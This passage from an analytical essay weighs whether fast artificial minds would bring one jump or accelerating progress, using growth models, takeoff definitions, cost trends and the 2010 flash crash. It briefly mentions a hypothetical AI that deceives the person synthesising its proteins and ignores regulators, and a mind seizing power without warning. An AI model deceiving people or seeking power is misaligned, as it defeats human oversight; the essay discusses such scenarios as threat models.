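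Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. They cite the prediction of a century's progress in a few years as an example of technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will transform society by itself and sweep away whatever stands in its way. They say this view often ignores such obstacles. That is unfair to Amodei, who lists laws, habits and the behaviour of governments among the limits and explicitly rejects the idea that intelligence would transform the world within days.

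They disagree more about how quickly those limits could be overcome. Amodei expects that intelligence will be used to get around them, for example by designing better trials or replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether drug testing could be faster and whether computer simulations could do some of it. But they think institutions would have to change first, and that technology won't bring about that change. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention where mistakes are dangerous.

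The vaccines show that institutions can move much faster than usual. But that was in an emergency, with governments paying for factories before anyone knew the results, and with so much infection around that trials quickly showed who was protected. By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues point out that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. There are still too few cases like these to say how quickly hospitals and regulators would adapt to a large, steady supply of good new drugs.

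Rules delay only the minds that follow them. Amodei assumed an AI that wouldn't break laws or harm people to save time. The mind in Yudkowsky's scenario asks nobody for approval and is willing to deceive the person who mixes its proteins. It could ignore regulators but would still have to wait for its experiments.

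## One-time jump or continuing acceleration

If fast minds made research ten times faster, even counting the time spent waiting for experiments, the world might get several decades of inventions early and then return to its old pace of growth. Or each year's inventions might speed up the next year's research, so that progress keeps accelerating. The claim that fast minds would be a discontinuity is much easier to defend in the second case.

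### Hanson's one-time jump

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, Hanson argued that faster calculation amounts to a fall in the cost of certain kinds of production, whether the speed comes from a cleverer mind or a faster clock. If the cost falls once, the world's output rises once, and growth afterwards need not be any faster. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent a year and fast minds suddenly raise it by half. The jump is worth about 14 years of ordinary growth, but output still doubles every 23 years afterwards.

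Hanson pointed out that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades, yet chips had not improved at an accelerating rate, because the design problems had become harder too. Returns to learning also diminish, as students learn the most useful ideas first and factory workers improve more slowly the more they practice. He also noted that economic growth had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years while neurons stayed the same, and that it had changed little over the previous century while processors became vastly faster.

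Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the email debate, replied that computers might still be too small a share of all thinking to affect growth. If they did a thousandth as much thinking as humanity, and that amount doubled every year, they would add only about 3 per cent to the total after five years. After ten years they would match humanity, and within a few more the total would nearly double annually. Slow growth so far is therefore compatible with very fast growth later, though it is no evidence for it. Hanson answered that even if computers came to dominate, total computing power would double perhaps every two years at the rates of the time, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. It would still be far faster than the economy has ever grown.

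The philosophers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse made an argument similar to Finney's in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimated that the total thinking done by AI was growing about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grew by about 4 per cent. This comparison overstates the difference because it counts improvements in AI's hardware and software but not the better tools that people also get each year.

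### Shrinking doublings

Yudkowsky's early case for acceleration begins with researchers who run on the computers they are improving. In November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, a message to an email list, announced an essay called *Staring Into the Singularity*. He was seventeen. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reprinted its opening, which assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once AIs of human ability do the research, the two years are years of their own time. The first doubling takes two years by the outside clock. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

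2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

In theory, computing speed becomes infinite after four years. The essay predicted that AI would match the human brain's raw processing power in 2021. Papworth compared this reasoning to an old joke in which extrapolating the number of Elvis impersonators makes them a third of humanity by 2019.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave a version with a first doubling of 18 months, which reaches infinity after 36, and expressed the idea as an equation. Let *t* be outside time and *y* the time the researchers have lived through. If computing speed grows exponentially with the researchers' own time, and they think at that speed, then

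d*y*/d*t* = e<sup>*y*</sup>, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

in suitable units. As *t* approaches the constant *C*, *y* goes to infinity. Here the researchers benefit from each small improvement immediately, instead of waiting for a complete doubling. With a first doubling of two years of research, infinity therefore arrives after 2.9 years instead of four.

Hanson objected in 1998 that if more thinking shortened the doubling time, earlier increases in thinking should have done so. The world's population had tripled since 1930, and the number of people designing computers had grown too, but the doubling time hadn't fallen to match. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback, and that it was not a plausible forecast.

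### When each doubling is harder than the last

Hanson's objection and Yudkowsky's series can be compared by asking how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of speed takes *c* times as much work as the one before. The researchers also work twice as fast after each doubling, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of *c*/2. If the first doubling takes two years, the total for all of them is

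2 + 2(*c*/2) + 2(*c*/2)<sup>2</sup> + ... = 2 / (1 − *c*/2) years

as long as *c* is below 2. Yudkowsky's original series is the case *c* = 1, in which the work never gets harder.

| *c* | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 16 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 20 years | No limit: every doubling takes 2 years |
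| 2.5 | 67 years | No limit: each takes 25 per cent longer than the last |
| 3 | 227 years | No limit: each takes 50 per cent longer than the last |

At *c* = 2, the extra speed exactly offsets the extra difficulty, so growth is steady and exponential. Above 2, the researchers keep getting faster but their progress slows down. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas become harder to find, provided the difficulty doesn't rise too quickly.

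### Physical limits and fixed delays

No real series reaches infinity. Signal speed, power and cooling limit any machine, as they limit a fast brain emulation, and a transistor can't be smaller than an atom. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom.

If the researchers start at human speed, N = 1,000,000 is 20 doublings away. With *c* = 1, they finish the twentieth doubling about two minutes before the four years are up. A limit at that point would determine their final speed but would hardly change when they reached it. Their speed would then stay constant, and Hanson's description would apply again, since faster hardware would have caused one enormous jump and could contribute nothing more.

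Temporary obstacles matter less to fast researchers if thinking can overcome them. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a blog post from December 2008, Yudkowsky imagined chip progress stalling for ten years until engineers made a difficult breakthrough. If the engineers thought 64 times faster than people, the stall would last about eight weeks in outside time.

A delay that thinking can't shorten has a much greater effect. Suppose each doubling also needs six months of manufacturing. With *c* = 1, the doublings take 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year, 9 months and so on, but never less than six months. Ten of them take nine years instead of four, and growth settles into an ordinary exponential in which speed quadruples every year. That would still be very fast, but the series no longer converges. Any fixed delay, however short, has this effect.

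Yudkowsky compared such delays to the delayed neutrons in a nuclear reactor, which appear some time after the atom splits. In the first controlled chain reaction, in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. If the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that were delayed had come out immediately like the rest, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Slow tools might similarly hold back an AI that could otherwise improve itself very quickly.

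He also suggested a way to tell whether thinking or equipment limits a field. Most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that their equipment isn't the main constraint. Particle accelerators, large telescopes and chip factories run around the clock, so by this test equipment limits the work done there, even if chip designers would benefit from thinking faster.

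### Speed in a model of idea production

Economists commonly describe the growth of technology with an equation like this one:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *R* / *A*<sup>β</sup>

*A* is the level of technology, and *R* is research effort, here the number of researchers multiplied by their speed. θ is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In this model each doubling of *A* takes 2<sup>β</sup> times as much work as the one before, so *c* = 2<sup>β</sup>.

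A tenfold increase in the researchers' speed raises *R* tenfold, and growth immediately becomes ten times as fast. But *A* then rises more quickly too, which uses up the easier ideas sooner. Take β = 1, a fixed number of researchers and initial growth of 5 per cent a year:

| Years after the speedup | Growth without it | Growth with it | Technology compared with no speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% | 1 times |
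| 10 | 3.3% | 8.3% | 4 times |
| 20 | 2.5% | 4.5% | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 8.5 times |

Technology ends up close to ten times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, but the two growth rates become almost equal. This is Hanson's one-time jump, spread over decades. People living through the first few years could easily mistake it for a permanent change in the growth rate.

The result is different if better technology also makes the researchers faster. Suppose *A* is the speed of the computers they run on, so that *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*<sup>1 − β</sup>. Growth accelerates if β is below 1, stays constant if β equals 1, and slows down if β is above 1. The dividing line is the same as before, because β = 1 means *c* = 2.

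Researchers often state the strength of this feedback as *r* = 1/β, the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research doubles. Acceleration requires *r* above 1. Hanson and Yudkowsky were therefore describing two cases of the same model, and the value of *r* in a given field determines which applies.

### Estimates for chips and software

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom built a model like Yudkowsky's. It assumes that a steady design effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months. Thorstad objected that the historical gains in hardware had required increasing effort. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but only because the industry put in far more labour and capital. Progress per unit of research effort fell 18-fold.

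This figure gives an estimate of *c*. The work per doubling rose 18-fold over the 21.5 doublings in those 43 years, so each doubling took about 1.14 times as much work as the last. That is well below 2 and corresponds to an *r* of about 5. If researchers gained speed as quickly as chips gained transistors, and nothing else held them up, the doublings would take 4.7 years in total instead of four. Thorstad's evidence for diminishing returns in chip research is therefore compatible with acceleration.

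Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion without the 18-fold figure. He argued that any regular increase in difficulty steep enough to prevent acceleration would also have prevented human engineers from making exponential progress. Humans could still have sustained it by increasing their research effort as fast as the chips improved, but at *c* = 2 that effort would have had to grow about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Carl Shulman made much the same point to Yudkowsky, observing that Intel doesn't employ 343 million people.

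The estimate has two weaknesses. First, it counts transistors, but more transistors don't automatically make a mind faster. The speed at which processors carry out consecutive steps almost stopped rising in 2004, although transistor counts kept growing. A brain emulation could use the extra transistors to do more work in parallel, but only until memory or communication limited its speed. Second, the estimate treats all research spending as thinking, although part of that money paid for equipment, and each new generation of chips needs a factory that costs billions of dollars.

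In other fields there may be no feedback, because a new drug or a better wheat plant doesn't make an artificial researcher think faster. Returns on research have also fallen in some of these fields. Thorstad reports that American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Fast minds could still make many discoveries in these fields sooner, but progress would accelerate only as long as the minds kept getting faster.

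Software is a better candidate for rapid feedback, because an improved program can run on existing chips immediately. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this possibility. It assumes only that ordinary improvements in AI software help to produce further ones, not that ability leaps suddenly.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates of *r* for four kinds of software: computer vision, AI systems that learn by trial and error, and two families of programs for solving logical and planning problems. Doubling the research effort generally more than doubled the software's efficiency, so *r* was above 1. But the computer vision data covered only ten years and the trial-and-error data only four. All four tasks are narrower than improving a general AI researcher, and the methods for estimating *r* have serious known flaws. One of the two authors later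 put the chance of an intelligence explosion from software alone at about 40 per cent.

A small error in *r* would change the answer. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last, and if the first takes six months, the whole series takes about four and a half years. At *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last, so progress never accelerates. Both calculations assume that research effort grows in proportion to the software's efficiency. If researchers also need more chips for their experiments, the feedback will be weaker.

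Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call modern computers 33 million times more intelligent. In Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, as in chess, exponential growth in computing brought at best linear gains. This objection is strong against the idea that intelligence itself will keep doubling, but weaker against a pure speedup, because an emulation on hardware that runs it twice as fast does twice as much thinking by definition. The estimates of *r* already take into account how much the extra thinking achieves.

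He also warns against extending a fast-growing curve too far. A 1960 model fitted to past growth predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed without a shortage of resources because people chose to have fewer children, and the United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion. Even an *r* measured well above 1 could later fall for reasons nobody had included in the model.

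### Did faster computers speed up chip design?

By 2008 chip designers had relied on computers for decades, so some people argued that better computers were already feeding back into chip design. Yudkowsky disagreed in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, comparing the designers to someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a bond that pays $500 a year. If the owner spends the $500, income rises once, by half a per cent. It grows exponentially only if the owner keeps reinvesting the payments. Engineers who ran on the computers they designed would be like an owner who reinvests.

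Yudkowsky proposed testing the strength of the feedback by asking how different computers would change the rate of progress. He guessed that if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, the time per doubling would rise from 18 months to perhaps 19, and that with sealed computers from 2018 it would fall to perhaps 17. If the engineers themselves ran on the chips, and received chips six doublings ahead of their time, they would progress 64 times as fast by the outside clock.

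Jed, a former Intel employee who had run an AI laboratory in the company's process engineering department, disputed the guess in the comments. He said engineers had to find the slowest paths through a chip and check their corrections with physical simulations, and better simulations let them work closer to the limits. One engineer had built a system that used an electron microscope to watch the charges in a working chip, and had used it to find faults nobody else could diagnose. Jed thought progress rose almost in proportion to computing power, and that with computers from ten years in the future, a design cycle might run hundreds of times faster if nothing else changed.

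But the manufacturing process, rather than the design, determines how many transistors fit on a chip. Process development needs many physical experiments, and Jed cautiously assumed that faster computers wouldn't speed it up at all. On that assumption, Intel would have produced more designs, and more radical ones, while the number of transistors per chip grew about as fast as before. Jed's account therefore refutes Yudkowsky's guess about design but leaves his guess about Moore's law open. Yudkowsky thanked Jed and said he hadn't known how heavily the work depended on simulating physics.

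Jed had also explained that Intel couldn't easily replace a faster processor with several slower ones, because software that uses many processors is hard to write. By then, the serial speed of processors, the rate at which they take one step after another, had almost stopped rising. If serial speed had been the main limit on chip research, transistor counts should have fallen behind their old trend, but according to Yudkowsky they were still on it in 2013. This suggests that serial speed was not the main limit, though Intel also learned to run more of its simulations in parallel.

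Hanson objected more generally, in the same comments, that many things in an economy encourage one another's growth without making growth accelerate. He thought Yudkowsky's model left out factors that even the simplest growth models include. The value of *c* or *r* is enough to determine whether growth accelerates when a single technology makes its own researchers faster, but not in an economy where chips also depend on mines, power stations and customers.

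By 2013, Yudkowsky no longer expected faster chips to be a main cause of an intelligence explosion, because new chip factories take years to build. He thought an AI would gain more, and sooner, by improving its own algorithms or spreading to existing computers.

### When AI does the research

Language models can now do part of the research that improves them. In Jaffe and Sherburn's 2026 tests, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than people did in their best attempts at eight AI research problems. Such tests measure skill on set problems, so they don't show how much AI speeds up research as a whole.

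The amount of code that AI writes is a poor measure of that speedup. A program can be longer without being more useful, and when code becomes easier to produce, people ask for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write before. If coding takes half the time of a research project and AI makes the coding 50 times as fast, then by Amdahl's law the whole project becomes less than twice as fast. If coding takes a quarter of the time, the project becomes only about 1.3 times as fast.

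The share of research that AI does is closer to what matters for feedback. If people do as much research as before and AI's work makes up a quarter of the new total, that total is 1/0.75, or about 1.33 times what people would have done alone. The true gain could be larger if AI also helps with the work that people lead. It could be smaller if AI mostly does less important projects, or if a shortage of computing power delays experiments.

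Once AI does a large share of the thinking in a field, Finney's explanation for the lack of acceleration no longer applies there. But a rising AI share speeds up research even if Hanson is right. By the same arithmetic, a share of 50 per cent would double the total and a share of 90 per cent would multiply it by ten. Research would accelerate while AI took over more of the work, but the acceleration could still end once little was left to take over.

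To tell a one-time jump from continuing acceleration, we would need to know how much total research, by people and AI, each further doubling of AI's efficiency takes. If that amount less than doubles each time, and chips and experiments keep up, progress will keep accelerating after AI has taken over the research. If it more than doubles, progress will slow down again, however fast the researchers think.

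## When a change counts as sudden

Progress can accelerate for decades without a single jump, and it can jump once and then carry on at its old pace. So knowing whether research will keep speeding up doesn't settle premise 4, that fast minds would arrive without a long intermediate stage. People who argue about this premise sometimes expect much the same events and disagree only about whether to call them sudden. They use "discontinuity" in at least four senses:

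1. A quantity goes from one value to another without passing through the values in between.
2. A quantity leaps far ahead of its earlier trend.
3. The takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far above it, is short.
4. Events move too quickly for people to respond.

A change can be continuous and still be sudden in the sense that people have no time to react. A missile, for example, accelerates smoothly but may arrive before anyone can respond.

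### Jumps with no values in between

The case for fast minds doesn't depend on a jump in the strict mathematical sense, an idea Vinge rejected in 1998. He thought the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was its suggestion that something becomes infinite. He had meant only that a simple, smooth model of progress would fail at some point and people would need a more complicated one.

Counts do skip values. The number of scooters of a new brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely many years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets such cases aside, because every new product begins this way. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies how AI might develop.)

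N can start at a high value for a similar reason. It compares work of equal quality, so N for a job has no value until a machine can do that job properly, and its first value may be far from 1. Language models wrote faster than people long before their writing was worth reading, and when GPT-5 matched professionals on some office documents, it was already about 90 times faster.

AI Impacts doubts that a new technology ever starts high on a measure that matters. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, but nobody wanted width for its own sake. When people do want something, they have usually made progress towards it by other means, as human researchers have in research. A machine that could do any research at N = 100 would do as much thinking as about 440 people, in a world with some nine million researchers. N would have gone from no value to 100, but the total amount of research would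 hardly have changed until there were many such machines.

### Jumps ahead of the trend

A jump in an existing trend is easier to measure, because we can ask how early it came. For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), researchers extended each earlier trend and counted the years of ordinary progress that a new record represented:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / progress per year − years since the last value

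Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now reaches 800. It has made 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large.

A technology can jump far ahead of the trend on one measure but not on another. Before the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, no message could cross the ocean faster than a ship. The cable put message speed 2,085 years ahead of its trend, but it didn't make passenger crossings any faster. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in the explosive energy that a given sum of money could buy. Similarly, if discoveries had to wait for experiments, thinking speed could jump far ahead while the rate of discovery stayed much closer to its trend.

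Large jumps are rare. Grace (2020) examined 38 trends, many of them chosen because a jump seemed likely, and found only ten events that clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its previous trend. Another five clearly put one between ten and a hundred years ahead. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher extends. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the earlier trend in ship size if that trend was exponential, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it was hyperbolic, meaning the growth rate was itself rising.

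The faster a trend already is, the fewer years of progress a given jump represents. When something grows by a constant factor *g* each year, a sudden increase by a factor *r* equals ln *r* / ln *g* years of growth at that rate. If speed had been rising 1.4-fold a year, an overnight thousandfold increase would be a 20-year jump. If it had been rising 13-fold a year, the same increase would be a jump of only 2.7 years, and a millionfold increase would be a jump of 5.4 years. AI Impacts wouldn't count even that millionfold increase as a moderate discontinuity, though anyone who had to deal with the new minds would surely call it sudden.

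### Short takeoffs

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long the whole transition lasts. AI Impacts summarizes his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days).

Bostrom uses "verticality" to mean an extremely steep rise. Even a rise that steep is continuous if it passes through every value on the way up. It also need not jump ahead of the earlier trend, if that trend was already getting steeper. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* also distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from a fast but continuous one, and notes that world output over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbolic curve. Growth that looks like a break with the past may follow the same curve as earlier growth.

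More used the phrase "a Surge, not a Singularity" to reject Verticality while accepting rapid acceleration. He thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, which would still be quick by historical standards. He also allowed that superintelligence might appear discontinuously, but even then he expected its effects on the world, including the economy, to be continuous.

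Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic test in which a takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. According to AI Impacts, world output has probably failed a version of this test with longer periods only before 3000 BC, when a doubling took centuries or millennia.

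*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that steady technical progress can fail the test. Suppose AI produces a thousandth of the world's output and its production grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. Total output grows by 4 per cent in the first year, 12 per cent in the second and 80 per cent in the third, then more than fivefold in the fourth. AI grows at the same rate throughout, but the economy seems to take off suddenly because AI was too small a part of it for anyone to notice. Output could also give no warning, since a mind that set out to seize power wouldn't need to double the world's production first.

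### Passing through human speed

The main objection to premise 4 is that a large final ratio doesn't imply a jump. Computers became more than a million times faster in the second half of the twentieth century, and people could buy almost every speed in between at some point. An artificial mind might likewise run at a tenth of human speed when it first worked, then at human speed, then ten times faster. At each stage people could study it and prepare for the next.

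How long this would take depends on how quickly thinking gets cheaper. If a mind of human ability runs at N = 0.1 on a fixed budget, and its owner spends every saving on speed, reaching N = 100 requires a thousandfold fall in cost. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold fall would take ln 1,000 / ln 13, or about 2.7 years. If all the savings came from hardware, which has been getting cheaper by about 30 per cent a year (roughly 1.4-fold), it would take about 20 years.

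| Speedup factor reached | Costs fall 13-fold a year | Costs fall 4.7-fold a year | Costs fall 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 months | 1.5 years | 7 years |
| 10 | 1.8 years | 3 years | 14 years |
| 100 | 2.7 years | 4.5 years | 21 years |
| 1,000 | 3.6 years | 6 years | 27 years |

None of these paths contains a jump. In Bostrom's terms, the first two are moderate takeoffs and the last is a slow one.

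The middle column uses a rate of 13-fold a year, which is how fast Roodman and Bye found the cost of a given level of performance falling two years after AI first reached it. The cost falls much faster at first, about 75-fold a year. If the decline slowed steadily from the higher rate to the lower one, the mind would reach human speed after about 7 months, N = 10 after 16 months and N = 100 after 32 months. Reaching N = 100 would take about as long as at a constant 13-fold, but the mind would spend less time slower than a person, when it is easiest to study safely.

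Other estimates of how fast the price falls differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found the price fell 24.5-fold per year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold per year on another. At those rates, the thousandfold increase would take 2.2 and 5.9 years respectively.

Savings also convert only partly into speed. Roodman and Bye suggest that competition removes companies' profit margins soon after a new level of performance appears, which would lower prices without making the models think faster. One reader of their article objected that prices may have fallen faster than costs because investors have been covering AI companies' losses. Some ways of cutting costs, such as serving more users in each batch, even reduce speed.

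Price also tends to rise faster than speed. At OpenAI's prices, up to 14 times the speed costs about 84 times as much per hour. If that relationship held at every speed, a 13-fold drop in price would pay for only a 4.6-fold speedup, and going from N = 0.1 to N = 100 would take about 4.5 years instead of 2.7.

Owners may also prefer better minds, or more of them, to faster ones. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running the leading models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that up to nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. The leading models have hardly sped up. At its standard speed, GPT-6 Astra writes slightly more slowly than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. So far, companies have spent most of the savings on things other than speed.

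A brain emulation might follow yet another path. The 13-fold figure includes improvements in the design and training of language models, but an emulation has to copy an existing brain. Its owners would get the savings from hardware and from any shortcuts they found in their own software.

### When the software comes last

The gradual path requires somebody to have the software by the time hardware can run it at a tenth of human speed. If nobody does, hardware passes through the slow stages with no mind to run, which creates a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* adds that once one powerful AI system existed, many more would probably soon follow.

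Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the common argument that cheap hardware would bring human-level software within about two decades. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarizes their conclusion that an early transition will probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. A project that succeeds early has only just enough computing power, so its first mind is slow and expensive, while a later project can run its mind on hardware that has had years to improve.

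Suppose a fixed budget could already buy enough hardware to run a mind at human speed, but the software takes another ten years. If the computing power that budget buys grows 1.4-fold a year and all of the gain goes into speed, the first mind will run at 29 times human speed (N = 29). If the software takes twenty years, the first mind will run at about 840 times human speed. In either case, outsiders would have seen repeated failures but no slower minds beforehand.

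Those figures are probably too high for a single mind, because memory and the links between chips have sped up more slowly than hardware has become cheaper. An overhang would therefore increase the number of minds more than the speed of each.

How the software improves also matters. AI Impacts compares a new AI system to a new audio player, which anyone can copy to millions of computers at once. But a new player causes no great jump, because it replaces a slightly worse one already on those computers. If the software for a human-level mind improves in small steps, the version before it will be nearly as good and already running on the same cheap hardware at about the same speed. An overhang makes a jump bigger, but the jump happens only if the software goes from useless to capable in one step.

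Brain emulation could arrive suddenly, because an emulation with a serious error might not think at all, rather than think less well. Language models have been useful at many levels of ability, so their improvement has been easier to see.

Speed could cause smaller jumps even when the software improves gradually. People can usually combine a machine's strengths with their own, which spreads the benefit over time. Drivers, for example, used computers for navigation long before any car could drive itself. AI Impacts makes an exception for speed, because a careful human driver can't make use of the speed of a computer that is fast but drives dangerously. Office work has the same problem when a professional has to check every result. Most of the machine's speed is wasted until people trust it with the whole job, and then they get the full benefit at once. Different jobs will reach that point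 at different times, so the economy as a whole could still change smoothly.

### Which pattern AI has followed

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI tests into a single scale. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, reports that the highest score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason before they answer. Models without this reasoning improved by 6 points a year. The table compares record scores with a line that starts at o1-mini, one of those first models, and rises by 14 points a year.

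| Model | Release | Score | Score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 137 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 140 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 145 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 149 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 154 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 161 |

Reasoning models brought a small jump in scores, followed by a lasting change in the rate of improvement. The previous best score was 130, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. o1-mini was a little under a year ahead of the trend by AI Impacts' formula, using the older rate of 6 points a year.

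Claude Fable 5.2 may have been another jump. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, gives it a score of 174 in November 2026, about half a year ahead of the trend line. But part of the apparent jump could come from a change of scale. Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new method from the same month. The original GPT-4 scores 122 on Globaia's chart, compared with 126 in Epoch's earlier table.

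A jump of ten years at the current rate would be 140 points, more than the gap of about 120 points between Fable 5.2 and StableLM, a weak model from April 2023 that scored 54. Nothing in the record comes close to a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. However, the index measures ability rather than speed, and even the highest scorers have practical weaknesses. When Epoch gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees.

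Steady progress has still surprised almost everyone. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. It reached 94 per cent in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

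These surprises came more from misjudging the trend than from breaks in it. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster pace since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how steady progress appears in test scores. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so a system can seem stuck near zero for years and then pass most of a test within months.

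Todd says the forecasters who expected little change in employment and economic output by now were right. So far this looks more like More's surge than a singularity, because AI's abilities are growing quickly while the wider economy follows slowly. But it also fits the early years of the example in which AI's share of output was too small to notice, so we can't tell from it which kind of takeoff will follow.

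*AI 2027*, a well-known fast-takeoff scenario, has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario's predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measured progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. An update in July raised this to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, not counting any help from AI in doing the research.

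### When people cannot respond in time

A smooth rise in speed can still have abrupt effects. Missile-defence software that is slightly too slow is worthless, but a small speedup can make it work. AI Impacts calls such cases payoff thresholds and doubts that they cause many jumps in value. If a slightly faster gun were worth a hundred times as much, makers would spend up to a hundred times as much to build it, and the higher price would cancel most of the buyer's gain. This argument applies when people can see the threshold and want to cross it, but not when they cross it by accident.

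American financial markets crossed a threshold on 6 May 2010, in the flash crash. According to a joint report that September by the two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose price followed an index of leading shares. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them again, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

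By 2:45, high-frequency traders were passing contracts around so quickly that they traded more than 27,000 in about 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The exchange's computers then automatically halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. The Dow Jones index of leading companies had at one point been down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

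None of these programs was a mind, and electronic trading had been getting faster for years, so there was no break from the trend. But events moved too fast for the people in charge to respond. The automatic halt worked because somebody had designed it in advance, and its five seconds gave computers enough time to change course, though not enough for people to discuss what to do.

The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 were slower but much more widespread. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap AI models and kept trying for longer. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month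 in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026).

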